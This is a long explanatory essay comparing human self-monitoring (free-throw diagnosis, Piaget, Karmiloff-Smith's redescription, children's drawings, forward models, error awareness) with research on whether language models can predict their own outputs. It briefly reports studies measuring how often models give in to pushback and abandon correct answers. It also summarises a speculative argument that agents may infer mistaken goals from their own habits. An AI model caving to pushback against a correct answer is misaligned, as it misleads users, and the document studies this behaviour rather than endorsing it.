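# How human minds model their own actions, and whether language models can model their own outputs

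## What it means for a system to model its own actions

A self-model is a system's internal representation of how it behaves or works, which the system can use. Psychologists study self-models in people as part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. Researchers in artificial intelligence now look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Self-models are difficult to study in both cases because a person or program can act well with no description of how it acts, and can also give a fluent description that has little to do with its actions. Useful evidence has to come from situations in which a system could do one well and the other badly.

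### A missed shot

Suppose a basketball player keeps missing free throws. After the fourth miss she thinks "I drop my elbow", holds the elbow up on the next attempt, and scores. Her shooting is a skill. Her nervous system turns the sight of the basket into a movement, even when she misses, without her knowing how. Her thought about the elbow represents that skill, and it could be wrong (perhaps her knees were the problem). When she raises her elbow, she uses the representation to change the skill. These can occur separately. Some players shoot well but cannot explain how, others identify the fault but fail to fix it, and a player may improve through repetition without thinking about technique.

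Cleary and Zimmerman (2001), in *Self-Regulation Differences during Athletic Practice by Experts, Non-Experts, and Novices*, questioned 43 adolescent boys while they practised free throws. According to the website Priceonomics, the experts had made over 70% of their free throws that season, while the non-experts, who played at the same level of competition, had made under 55%. After consecutive misses, the psychologists asked each boy why he had missed. More than half of the experts named a fault of technique, such as an elbow going to the left, while the others tended to say things like "I was thinking too much". The reasons the boys gave also predicted the strategies they chose next. According to a university summary, *Self-Regulation Is Important for Practice*, the groups did not differ in their knowledge of basketball, so the difference seems to lie in what the players represented about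 their own shooting.

Comparing groups cannot show whether good diagnosis makes good shooters or long practice produces both, but a training study comes closer. In *Training Physical Education Students to Self-Regulate during Basketball Free Throw Practice*, Cleary, Zimmerman and Keating (2006) taught 50 college students varying amounts of self-regulation, covering the time before, during and after a shot. Students who trained in two or three of these phases shot more accurately than the rest and corrected their form more often after a miss. Because the training combined several skills, we cannot attribute the gain to self-diagnosis alone.

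### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it takes in the text so far, including the part of its reply it has already written, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A system's policy is the rule that turns situations into probabilities of actions. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token.

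One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B), each of which updates the lists using information from earlier in the text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. A procedure called sampling then picks one token at random according to those probabilities or, at a setting called temperature 0, takes the most likely one. That token is added to the text, and the next forward pass begins. The network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change during a conversation.

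A model's own words therefore become part of its input. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation as a short-term store that keeps every turn verbatim and that the model rereads at every step. Labels mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's. A turn labeled as the assistant's counts as the model's own even if someone else wrote it, and the researchers made use of this by placing identical text under different labels.

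*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two broad stages of training that produce the policy. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how existing documents continue, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. Good prediction requires a lot of knowledge. For example, reliably continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of multiplication. The resulting network is called a base model. In post-training, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights until the Assistant replies the way they want. In fine-tuning, they do this by training the model further on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, the replies are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Many current models also write out their reasoning before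 they answer. This reasoning consists of tokens from the same policy, and the model processes it like any other text.

Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning requires a self-model. Pretraining rewards predicting text that others wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards a good reply whether or not the model could have predicted that reply. But the training text is full of people describing their own minds, and Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can learn from such text to talk like an introspective agent without being one.

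### Producing an output and modelling it

At every step, a language model computes the exact distribution of its own next token, and no outsider could forecast that token better. Computing this distribution does not count as self-modelling, because the distribution is the behaviour itself. In the same way, a player's arm sends a ball somewhere without predicting where it will go.

Access to internal states is not enough to show that a language model models its own outputs, because every output depends on those states. A model that labels a film review as positive computes the label from its activations, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that no one takes this as the model introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Lindsey gives a case that looks more like self-knowledge. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating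 neurons that push it to say "love". The model may write "I am thinking about love". But it may have begun the sentence the way such sentences usually begin, then written "love" because of the stimulation, without first recognizing any thought about love. The sentence would then be true even though the model produced it without a self-model.

A test of self-modelling therefore has to ask a model what it would do. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) represents any question about a policy as a function f, where f(π, s) is the true answer for policy π in situation s. A model passes for a given f if it can directly and accurately compute f(π, s). In the paper's simplest example, the question is what the second word of the model's reply would be.

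Some made-up numbers show what this involves. A user asks what the weather is like in Bergen. Assume that each word is one token and that the model has only two ways to begin, "It" with probability 0.6 and "Bergen" with probability 0.4. After "It" comes "rains" (0.7) or "is" (0.3). After "Bergen" comes "is" (0.9) or "has" (0.1). The ordinary forward pass on the question yields the probabilities of the first word and nothing further. The second word depends on both branches:

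P(second word is "is") = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

The same sum gives 0.42 for "rains" and 0.04 for "has". In general, adding over every possible first word v,

P(second word is w) = Σᵥ π(v|s) · π(w|s, v)

The tester also has to specify the sampling rule. At temperature 0 this model writes "It rains", so the correct answer is "rains", even though the second word is more often "is" when the model samples freely.

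A model with permission to write before answering can produce "It rains", read its own text and report the second word. That takes no self-model, and a stenographer could do the same for anybody's speech. Answering at once is another matter. The model now faces a different text, s′, which contains the Bergen question inside a question about the reply. A forward pass on s′ has to favour the word that the policy would have produced two steps into its response to s. Nothing in the mechanics guarantees that the two agree, because π(·|s′) and π(·|s) are separate outputs of the same function. For this reason Naphade and colleagues forbid written reasoning. Their prompt has the model predict the k-th word it would output "when answering this question normally" and give that single word. (The main text lets k run from one to ten, the appendix from one to three.)

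The ban only stops the model from writing out a draft. The model might still work out the reply inside its forward pass and take the second word from it. Singh and colleagues call this simulation and do not count it as introspection in their strong sense. The model might also guess from how assistants usually open their replies, which any well-read outsider could do. A correct answer is not enough to tell which method the model used, so most experiments compare the model with an outsider who has the same information.

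Many questions worth asking concern a tendency, with no single reply to preview. Naphade and colleagues cover these by letting g be any property of a continuation and defining f as its expected value over the next K tokens:

f(π, s) = E[g(s, a₁, …, a_K)]

For the question "how often would you give in to pushback?", g equals 1 if the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects and 0 if it keeps the answer, and the expectation over many conversations is the rate at which it gives in. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measure this rate separately for each subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then ask the model to estimate it. Drafting one imaginary conversation would help the model very little, because an accurate estimate requires a summary of its behaviour across situations, which is closer to "I drop my elbow" than to a preview of the next throw.

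### Five abilities

Work on language models has looked for self-models in five places, each with its own standard of success.

| Ability | Example of a test | What researchers check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Representing coming text | Do the activations at the start of a line already carry the word that will end it? | The text the model goes on to write |
| Predicting behaviour | "How often would you give in to pushback?" | The measured rate |
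| Describing trained habits | "Do you favour risky options?", after fine-tuning on risky choices | The habit that training instilled |
| Judging likely success | "How likely are you to solve this problem?" | The actual rate of correct answers |
| Improving on past attempts | A second try after the model reviews its first | A second try without the review |

Success at one of these implies little about the others. Researchers can find a representation of upcoming text in a model's activations even if the model cannot answer questions about it. A model can also describe a habit accurately because it learned the description in training. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model without having examined its own architecture. Experiments are more telling when they train a habit through examples that never describe it. Improvement is ambiguous for the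 same reason it was with the basketball player. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scored well, so a policy can get much better without representing what went wrong before.

People who usually succeed can judge many of their successes correctly just by expecting to succeed. Maglott, Chiasson and Shull (2019), in *Influence of skill level on predicting the success of one's own basketball free throws*, had 20 collegiate and 20 recreational players shoot while hearing white noise and wearing glasses that blocked their vision as soon as the ball left the hand. After each of 30 shots, the player called "in" or "out". Collegiate players correctly called 82% of the shots they made but only 41% of those they missed. For recreational players, the figures were 58% and 52%. The researchers then separated players' ability to tell makes from misses from their general inclination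 to say "in". The two groups did not differ significantly in ability, but the collegiate players were much more inclined to say "in". Their calls seem to have relied largely on an expectation of scoring. Similarly, a language model that predicts success on every problem will appear to judge its own performance well when the problems are easy.

### What "itself" may refer to

When a question addresses a language model as "you", the word could mean the network, which is the weights and the policy they define over every possible text. That policy covers far more than helpful replies, since a network that has learned from novels and forums can also continue a pirate's monologue. "You" could also mean the Assistant, the character whose lines the network produces in a chat. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story, and they leave open how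 much of an AI system's behaviour this picture explains.

An experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) shows that whether a model wrote a text can depend on whether "the model" means the network or the Assistant character. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries as various characters, then judged, in its ordinary Assistant role, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for the Assistant's own summaries, 0.89 for a librarian's and 0.05 for a pirate's. Because the same network wrote all the summaries, denying the pirate's is wrong if the question is about the network, but correct if it is about the Assistant. G. concludes that, to the extent that the model has a self, it is the Assistant character. The experiment covers only one model, though G. also cites earlier findings that some post-trained models recognise their own writing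 and base models do not.

Finally, "you" may mean AI assistants in general. Models are trained on a great deal of text about such systems, so a model's answer about whether it gives in to pushback could reflect a theory of AI assistants as a class. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ask each question a second time about "capable AI agents in general", which is called a generic-subject control. If the general answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well, the answer about "you" does not show any knowledge specific to that model. In the notation above, the network sense concerns f(π, s) for any text s, the Assistant sense restricts s to conversations in which the network plays the Assistant, and the general sense replaces f(π, s) with an average over the policies of many models.

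Philosophers and AI researchers draw finer boundaries around an AI's identity. *The Artificial Self* argues that one can coherently place it at the running instance, the model or the persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, add the model family, its goals and its preferences as candidates, and observe that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications leave the matter open. Hao and Ho also found that fine-tuning could easily move the boundary. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 1% of responses from five open-weight models accepted an identical copy as "me". After fine-tuning on 1,200 short dialogues that equated "I" with the weights, 70% did. The figure was zero after fine-tuning on dialogues that equated "I" with the running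 process.

For self-prediction, it matters little whether a model predicts itself or an exact copy, because the same weights given the same text have the same policy. Distinguishing the model's own policy from the average assistant's is much more important, since a model could describe the average accurately without representing how its own policy differs.

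## How people turn their own skills into objects of thought

The basketball player who thinks "I drop my elbow" has turned part of her throw into something she can think about. Developmental psychologists have tried to explain how people become able to do this. They have mostly studied children, who can often do something well before they can explain it. The central argument has four premises:

1. A new skill is a procedure that the learner can run but cannot take apart.
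2. The learner later represents the skill again, in a form whose parts other mental processes can use.
3. With this new representation, the learner can change the skill on purpose, use parts of it elsewhere and explain it.
4. More practice alone does not produce the new representation.

If all of this is true, modelling one's own skills is a separate component of human cognition, and a learner could perform very well without it. There is good evidence that people can do things they describe wrongly, but it is much less certain how they become able to describe what they do.

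### Succeeding before understanding

Suppose a child counts ten pebbles from left to right, then from right to left, and gets ten both times. She can learn from the pebbles that they are grey and hard. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called this empirical abstraction, because the knowledge comes from the objects. She can discover that the order of counting makes no difference only from the organisation of her own actions, and Piaget called this reflecting abstraction. In his only treatise on the subject, *Studies in Reflecting Abstraction* (2001, first published in French in 1977), he credited it with many of the advances in human development, especially in mathematics. He did not think reflecting abstraction had to be conscious. A child could rely on the organisation of her actions for some time before she became aware of it, and Piaget called that later awareness reflected abstraction.

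Piaget's experiments on this delay appear in *The Grasp of Consciousness* (1976). Children from age four to adolescence walked on all fours, played tiddlywinks, built a ramp for a toy car and did other small tasks. They then explained how they had done each task, and some also had to instruct the interviewer. Their explanations contained surprising mistakes. For example, a child might crawl by moving each hand together with the opposite knee but say that both hands go first and then both knees.

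A mistake like this is more informative than silence, because a child who knew the sequence and only lacked the words would have little reason to describe a different one. Piaget concluded that a child becomes aware of an action by reconstructing it from her experience, rather than by simply noticing knowledge she already had. On this view, a person's account of her own skill is a theory about it. She has some evidence that nobody else has, such as the feeling in her limbs, but someone watching her crawl might still describe it better.

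### Representing a skill a second time

Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a psychologist from Piaget's Geneva school, tried to explain what changes in the mind when this happens. She called the process representational redescription. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines it as the process by which information already in a mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge for that mind. Piaget had described broad stages in children's thinking, but Karmiloff-Smith thought such general changes were rare and expected redescription to recur in one area of knowledge after another.

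Her most detailed account, *From meta-processes to conscious access* (1986), distinguishes four levels at which a person may hold the same knowledge.

| Level | What the person can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | Run the procedure, but only as a whole |
| Primary explicit (E-i) | Compare and link its parts, without being aware of them |
| Secondary explicit (E-ii) | Become aware of it, in its original form (as a movement or spatial layout, for example) |
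| Tertiary explicit (E-iii) | Connect it with other kinds of knowledge through a common code, and usually put it into words |

Each redescription is like a copy that leaves out some detail and makes the rest easier to use. The child keeps the original procedure and can still run it. On this theory, knowledge cannot go straight from the implicit level to the conscious ones.

Karmiloff-Smith's best example is the French word *un*, which means both "a" and "one". Young French children use it correctly in both senses. She thinks they begin with unconnected procedures for each use, such as one for asking for any handkerchief and another for saying how many there are. Some children then start to say *un mouchoir* for "a handkerchief" but *un de mouchoir* for "one handkerchief". Adults do not mark the difference this way, so the children probably did not copy it. Karmiloff-Smith infers that they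 have connected the two uses and are temporarily adding *de* to distinguish them. Later they drop the *de* and sound as they did at the start, but she argues that the same words now come from a different representation.

She also analysed 482 corrections that French-speaking children aged 4 to 12 made to their own speech, and 514 comments they made about words such as "a", "the" and "my". Some corrections fixed a mistake, as when a child changed "you hid the book" to "a book" because several books were present. Others were unnecessary. A child of six and a half changed "you hid a cup" to "the cup", although there was only one cup and either phrase would have identified it. Karmiloff-Smith takes the unnecessary corrections as a sign that the child has linked the words into a system, so that "a" now gets part of its meaning from its contrast with "the". The comments show when children could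 put that contrast into words. One nine-year-old explained that the speaker would have said "a biscuit" if there had been a lot of them.

| Age | Corrections that were unnecessary but reflected the system | Comments that mentioned the system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 0% |
| 6 | 58% | 3% |
| 7 | 84% | 5% |
| 8 | 82% | 15% |
| 9 | 97% | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 37% |
| 11–12 | 92% | 77% |

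The columns show shares of different totals, and Karmiloff-Smith warns against relying on the exact figures because not every age group did every task. But these problems would not easily explain a gap of several years. She concludes that "conscious verbal report reflects, rather than guides, internal representational change". If she is right, children can use a model of their own language for years before they can report it. They may never be able to report some of it. In a pilot study, older children and adults could not explain why they used a pronoun at one point in a story and a full noun at another.

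People can also give a correct explanation that has nothing to do with their skill. Karmiloff-Smith mentions children who could perfectly repeat the principles of arithmetic a teacher had taught them, but used methods that broke those principles when they did sums. Lindsey's example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer is similar.

Explicit knowledge may even make performance worse. Karmiloff-Smith had children aged 4 to 9 balance blocks on a narrow support. Many of the blocks were heavier at one end, some because of hidden weights. The youngest children balanced them all by feel, shifting each block until it stayed put. The six- and seven-year-olds insisted on placing every block at its geometric centre and discarded the ones that fell as impossible to balance. The oldest children, like the youngest, balanced them all. The six- and seven-year-olds could still balance every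 block when they were using them to build a house. Spensley (1995) reports in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility* that they could also balance the blocks by feel with their eyes closed.

Karmiloff-Smith explains the children's mistake by proposing that they had extracted a general rule, that things balance in the middle, from their own balancing procedures. But they could just as well have learned the rule by watching objects, most of which do balance near the middle. If so, this would be empirical abstraction in Piaget's terms, and the mistake would not be evidence of how the children represented their own skill.

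### Can young children take their drawings apart?

Children's drawings offer a more direct test of whether a new skill can be separated into parts. By five, children usually have a settled way of drawing a house. They draw a square body and a triangular roof, then add the chimney, windows and door. Karmiloff-Smith (1990), in *Constraints on representational change*, asked 54 children between 4 and 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and repeated this with a man and an animal. To draw the invented versions, the children had to change their usual routine.

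Almost all the children managed it. The four- to six-year-olds changed the size or shape of things or left parts out. The eight- to ten-year-olds also moved parts around and borrowed parts from other kinds of thing, for example by giving a house wings. Karmiloff-Smith compared the younger children's drawing to a compiled computer program, which runs quickly but gives no access to its steps. A younger child could leave out the last part by stopping early, but could not insert anything in the middle. She also tested this by asking eight five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads. Seven could do it only by slowly copying an example, although they could draw a house with wings. A child can add wings to a finished house, but adding a second head seems to require interrupting the routine.

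Spensley doubted this because a truly compiled routine should not let a child change the shape of a part either, and because Karmiloff-Smith had worked mostly from finished pictures, with few notes on the order in which the children drew things. Spensley filmed 28 children while they drew. In the middle of one drawing, she knocked a jar of pens onto the floor, pretending it was an accident, and asked the child to help pick them up. Every child she interrupted this way resumed drawing where they had stopped. When she asked for a man with a beard, all but two children drew the beard along with the face, and the two who left it until the end were not among the youngest.

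She also asked the children to draw a man that does not exist. Of the 16 children in her younger group, whose average age was five years and eight months, 12 changed their usual man, 11 of them partway through. She still found the difference between age groups that Karmiloff-Smith had found, since only older children inserted new parts, though only three of them did. For nine of the 28 children, the change could not be seen from the drawing alone. One boy of nearly six drew what looked like an ordinary man and explained that it was Jason Donovan, an actor and pop singer.

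Two other teams disagreed about how fixed the order of drawing is, partly because they measured it differently. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, recorded every element a child drew and found little sign of a fixed order. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997), in *Constraints on Representational Change*, recorded only the basic parts and did find one. In their four experiments, children aged 3 to 9 were asked to draw the man with two heads. The children were more flexible than Karmiloff-Smith had claimed, and some of those in earlier studies may have misunderstood the task. But a substantial number of young children remained inflexible over time, which misunderstanding could not easily explain. Some who failed drew two complete men, as if they had to finish the routine once they had started it. Zhi and colleagues suggest that even this might have come from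 a wish to keep the picture symmetrical, and they call the support for internal constraints "only qualified".

*Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior* (Picard and Vinter, 2007) is the most careful attempt to separate the possibilities. Picard and Vinter had 240 children aged 5 to 9 draw houses with wings, mushrooms with arms, a house transformed into a boot and a mushroom transformed into a castle. Some children drew from imagination, and others from a clay model, a photograph or a line drawing. They scored how far each child had combined the two objects. They measured rigidity separately, by how much of the usual drawing order the child had kept and how much of the usual drawing the child had completed before departing from it. Children became less rigid as their combinations improved, and rigidity declined before the combinations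 reached their best. The improvement was associated with an ability to depart from the usual drawing early, and had little to do with rearranging the usual order.

Together, these studies rule out the idea that young children's drawings run from beginning to end like a compiled program. According to Picard and Vinter, Karmiloff-Smith herself later revised this idea. Young children do seem to find it hard to break off a familiar routine early. A second representation of the routine would explain why this becomes easier, but Spensley suggests that better planning or more creativity could also explain it. Very young children could combine different kinds of object when experimenters told them exactly what to draw, so part of their difficulty may be thinking of something strange to draw.

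The theory also risks being circular. If the evidence that a child has redescribed her drawing routine is that she draws flexibly, redescription is not a well-supported explanation of that flexibility. Picard and Vinter partly avoid this problem by measuring rigidity separately, but neither of their measures detects a second representation.

### What sets the process off

Failure is one plausible reason for people to examine a skill. Piaget gave conflict a role in reflecting abstraction, and Lancaster University's glossary entry *Reflective abstraction* gives the example of a child who applies an operation, gets the right answer in one case and the wrong answer in another, and begins to reflect on the operation itself. In a model by the psychologists Marshall and Morton, awareness of language depends on detecting errors. Karmiloff-Smith objected that, on this model, a child could never become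 aware of any part of her language that she had learned without mistakes.

Karmiloff-Smith argued that children redescribe a procedure mainly because it succeeds. Failure helps a child build the procedure, but its stability, once it works reliably, prompts the child to redescribe it. She based this on the fact that children keep changing after they get things right. For example, a child who already uses *un* correctly has no mistake to correct when she invents *un de mouchoir*. The block experiment also suggests that failure isn't the main prompt, since the six- and seven-year-olds kept failing and held on to their rule.

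These examples show that reorganisation can happen without an obvious failure, but not that success causes it. Whether a child has succeeded also depends on the standard. "You hid a cup" successfully picks out the only cup, but an adult would normally say "the cup", and Karmiloff-Smith accepts that phrases like this violate the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. The child who corrects herself may have noticed this subtler failure. Spensley rejects both success and stability as triggers and proposes that people redescribe what they do throughout learning, even before they can do it well.

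Karmiloff-Smith distinguishes how knowledge becomes accessible over the years from what makes a person consult it at a particular moment, and this distinction resolves part of the dispute. She accepts that mistakes matter for the second question, which research on error monitoring in adults also studies. A missed free throw may well prompt a player to look for a fault in technique, but the miss does not explain why experts find one more often than other players do.

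Karmiloff-Smith argues that a child needs practice to reach a stable skill, but that some further process has to reorganise what the child has learned. Her best evidence is Böhme's study of children learning German possessives and genders. Children with high awareness at the start tended to perform well five months later, but high performance at the start did not predict high awareness later. This would fit the idea that performing well is not enough. But early performance did not predict later performance either, so the performance test may have been too unreliable to predict anything.

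Karmiloff-Smith also proposed a sharper test, which was still untried in 1986. Some children with hydrocephalus speak fluently despite a very low IQ. If their speech relies on procedures they have never redescribed, they should not make corrections like "a cup... the cup".

If practice is not enough, the other help a learner needs may come from other people. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that an adult first directs a child's activity and that the child gradually takes over. Spensley describes an experiment in which 18 mothers helped their children copy a puzzle. The two-and-a-half-year-olds mostly looked at the model puzzle when their mothers prompted them, while the older children more often looked on their own and then placed the right piece. The experiment shows control passing from mother to child, but it does not show that the mothers' guidance caused this.

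### New processes instead of new representations

A child could also learn to take her skills apart without representing them a second time. Abrahamsen (1993) developed this alternative in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a reply to an article by Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, who had claimed that the neural networks of the time lacked redescription. She grants that children gain access to knowledge that was previously available only within their procedures, but she thinks they may do so by learning new ways to use representations they already had.

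Her example is an imaginary child, Paloma, who knows what heads, arms and legs are before she can draw a person. She combines these concepts with her ability to draw circles and lines to form a slow, clumsy drawing routine: a small circle for the head, a bigger one below it for the body, then two legs and two arms. With practice the routine becomes fast and automatic, and its steps become linked to each other instead of to her concepts. She can now draw a person in one go, but can no longer access the steps for the legs separately.

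Later, someone asks Paloma to draw a man that does not exist, and she leaves out the left leg. On Abrahamsen's account, she has acquired two new processes. One picks out the relevant concept, LEG, and the other uses that concept to find the corresponding part of the routine. Later still, she draws a man with an arm and a leg swapped, because a third process lets her rearrange the concepts before she applies them to the routine. She combines her existing routine and concepts in new ways, without making a second version of the routine.

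Abrahamsen prefers this account partly because it is more economical. People need processes anyway for the many things they do with what they know, such as remembering it or drawing a person in the style of Picasso. She does not claim to have shown that the account is true. She says that theories of this sort go far beyond the data, and that both accounts would need to be implemented and compared.

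She also admits a difficulty. The process that finds the legs in a drawing routine ought to be general, so once Paloma has it, she should be able to take apart her other skills too. That would produce a broad change at a certain age, but Karmiloff-Smith insists that development does not work like that. Abrahamsen replies that Karmiloff-Smith's own results show a rough common timetable across several areas, with implicit knowledge at three or four years old, the first explicit level at about five and more advanced levels at about six or seven. She suggests that a new process may start inside one skill, spread to a few more and only then become general.

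The two accounts should differ most in what they predict for an older child who has just learned a new skill. If she already has the general processes and knows the parts of the task, Abrahamsen's account suggests that she should be able to vary the skill almost at once. Karmiloff-Smith's account suggests that she should first have to master it and then go through redescription again before she can vary it. The drawing studies cannot show which prediction is right, because they compare children of different ages on things they have drawn for years.

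Abrahamsen's objection challenges only the claim that people store a second representation of a skill. It is compatible with people treating the skill as something to examine and alter. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, takes a similar position. He regards the details of the theory as open to debate, but thinks that people do gain strategic control over their own thinking and that how they do so needs explaining.

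### From habits to goals

In the online essay *Value Formation*, Ruthenis (2022) extends this kind of reasoning from skills to values, and from children to capable agents in general, whether evolution or machine learning produced them. In Ruthenis's model, an agent starts with many heuristics, rules that respond to some part of a situation by recommending an action. One heuristic might choose chess moves and another might fold blankets. If the environment is complicated enough, the agent also develops a general-purpose search, which takes a model of the world and a desired result and finds actions that would bring that result about.

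The search can use only what is in the world model, which does not include the know-how in the heuristics. Ruthenis therefore expects the agent to reverse-engineer its own heuristics. It tracks when each one fires, which ones fire together or suppress each other, and what happens afterwards. It can also imagine situations and work out how each heuristic would respond. From this it infers what result a heuristic tends to produce, such as winning at chess, and records that result as a goal. It can then pursue the goal in ways the heuristic could not.

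The agent can also merge several goals into one. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, the man decides that what he values is high status, and he would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

Much of this matches the psychologists' argument. The heuristics work, but the agent can't access their parts. It represents them in a form that its other processes can use, which makes it more flexible. Ruthenis also doubts that training would make the heuristics readable, because improving the agent's ability to work them out would probably be quicker. In this account, the agent learns about its heuristics from when they fire and what they cause, much as an outside observer would. This is closer to Piaget's idea of reconstructing an action than to Karmiloff-Smith's idea of copying a procedure into a new form.

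The inference from how an agent acts to what it wants is new, and it needs the most support. A player who discovers that she drops her elbow does not conclude that she values dropping it. Ruthenis recognizes this problem and asks whether a heuristic for folding blankets should count as a value or merely as a skill, then answers that every heuristic counts as at least a weak value, though one as simple as blanket-folding would have little influence on the agent's final goals. Ruthenis gives no evidence for this beyond its plausibility.

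The essay contains no experiments, and Ruthenis lists several claims that still need proof. Two of these are that an agent's behaviour divides into distinct heuristics at all, and that nothing pushes those heuristics to become intelligible to the rest of the agent. One reader argued in a comment that heuristics might well share a format, because reusing each other's machinery is simpler, and saw no reason why they should lose control to the search.

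Even if an agent did all this, it could get its own goals wrong. Ruthenis acknowledges that the search cannot check its conclusions against how the heuristics really work. If Karmiloff-Smith is right about where their rule came from, the children with the blocks were in a similar position, because they drew the rule from their skill and followed it even though it was less accurate than the skill. An agent that made the same mistake about its values could end up pursuing a goal that none of its original habits had served.

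## How people monitor their own actions and how well they know them

The changes that Piaget and Karmiloff-Smith studied take months or years, but people also monitor their actions from moment to moment. Much of this monitoring happens too quickly for them to describe. The fastest kind checks whether a movement is going as planned. Slower kinds let a student decide she needs to keep studying, or let a shopper explain why she picked one pair of stockings over another. The slower kinds are not always more accurate. In one experiment, typists' fingers reacted to mistakes that the typists denied making.

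### Predicting the result of a movement

A person reaching for a cup cannot steer her hand by sight and touch alone, because the information arrives late. Sensory signals take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to reach the central nervous system, according to *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control*. If her hand moves at two metres per second, it travels 20 centimetres during a 100-millisecond delay. Corrections based on its old position tend to overshoot, first one way and then the other.

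The leading explanation is that the brain has a forward model, which predicts what the senses will report after a given command to the muscles. Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021), in *The Forward Model*, describe how this would work. As the brain prepares a voluntary movement, it makes a copy of the motor command, called the efference copy. The forward model uses the copy to predict the sensory result, and other circuits compare the prediction with the feedback that arrives. If x is the current state of the body, u is the command and y is the actual feedback, then

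ŷ = F(x, u)

e = y − ŷ

where F is the forward model, ŷ is its prediction and e is the prediction error. An error near zero means that the movement is going as planned. A larger error lets the brain correct the movement while it is still under way and send a better command next time. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, receives both motor commands and sensory feedback, so it is a good candidate for the place where the comparison happens, though Welniarz and colleagues still call their map of the circuit hypothetical.

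The same comparison may help people tell their own actions from outside events. Touching your own skin tickles less than the same touch from someone else, probably because your brain predicted the touch. If a neighbour bumps your arm while you are writing, the pen moves in a way you did not predict, so you do not feel responsible for the scrawl. But this feeling of control differs from a considered judgement that "I did that". Beliefs and context also influence the judgement, and people are more willing to take credit for good outcomes than for bad ones. Welniarz and colleagues conclude that prediction errors alone cannot explain it.

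A forward model is a limited self-model. It represents how the body responds to a command the brain has already chosen, but contains no information about the person's policy, π(a|s), which produced that command.

### Noticing a mistake

*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* describes a negative voltage at the scalp, called the error-related negativity, that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after people press the wrong key in a fast choice task. A positive voltage further back on the head, the error positivity, follows at about 200 to 500 milliseconds. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, the two signals peaked about 100 and 320 milliseconds after the muscles became active. People pressed a second key to report the mistake at about 567 milliseconds.

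It is unclear whether the early signal makes people aware of their mistakes, because studies disagree about whether it is larger for mistakes that people notice than for mistakes they miss. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, looked for mistakes that people would notice without this signal. Their 33 participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys to classify the middle one. The six surrounding letters were identical and always belonged to a different key from the middle letter, so pressing their key was always wrong, and the participants knew this. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. A participant who pressed the surrounding letters' key on one of these trials could know that she had made a mistake, but could not know the right answer.

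The researchers excluded from the main analysis twelve participants who rarely reported such mistakes. The other 21 reported 82% of them, about the same as when the middle letter was visible (84%). When they had pressed a key that might have been right, they answered "unsure" 93% of the time. The mistakes they reported produced the later brain signal but no measurable early one. Dumsky and colleagues conclude that the early signal depends on knowing the correct response, and that people can become aware of a mistake from other evidence, such as the rule about the surrounding letters.

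The absence of the early signal is less certain than the behavioural result. These trials had no correct responses to serve as a baseline, so the researchers used correct responses from trials on which the middle letter had appeared briefly. When they used correct responses from trials that showed the letter for longer, the mistakes did produce a significantly more negative voltage, which they attribute to a difference between the two baselines. Whether or not the signal was missing, most of the participants could tell that they had gone wrong by combining what they had just done with a rule they had learned. An observer who saw the key press and knew the rule could have worked it out too.

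### What typists' fingers register

In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, psychologists at Vanderbilt University, recruited people who typed more than 40 words a minute using all their fingers. The typists copied words while a program secretly changed some of what appeared on the screen, so that it differed from what they had typed. According to Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, the program put errors into about 6% of the words, for example by changing "sweat" to "swaet", and corrected about 45% of the errors the typists made.

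| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | What typists tended to report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | Normal |
| Error | Error | Error | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | Correct | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | Error | Normal |

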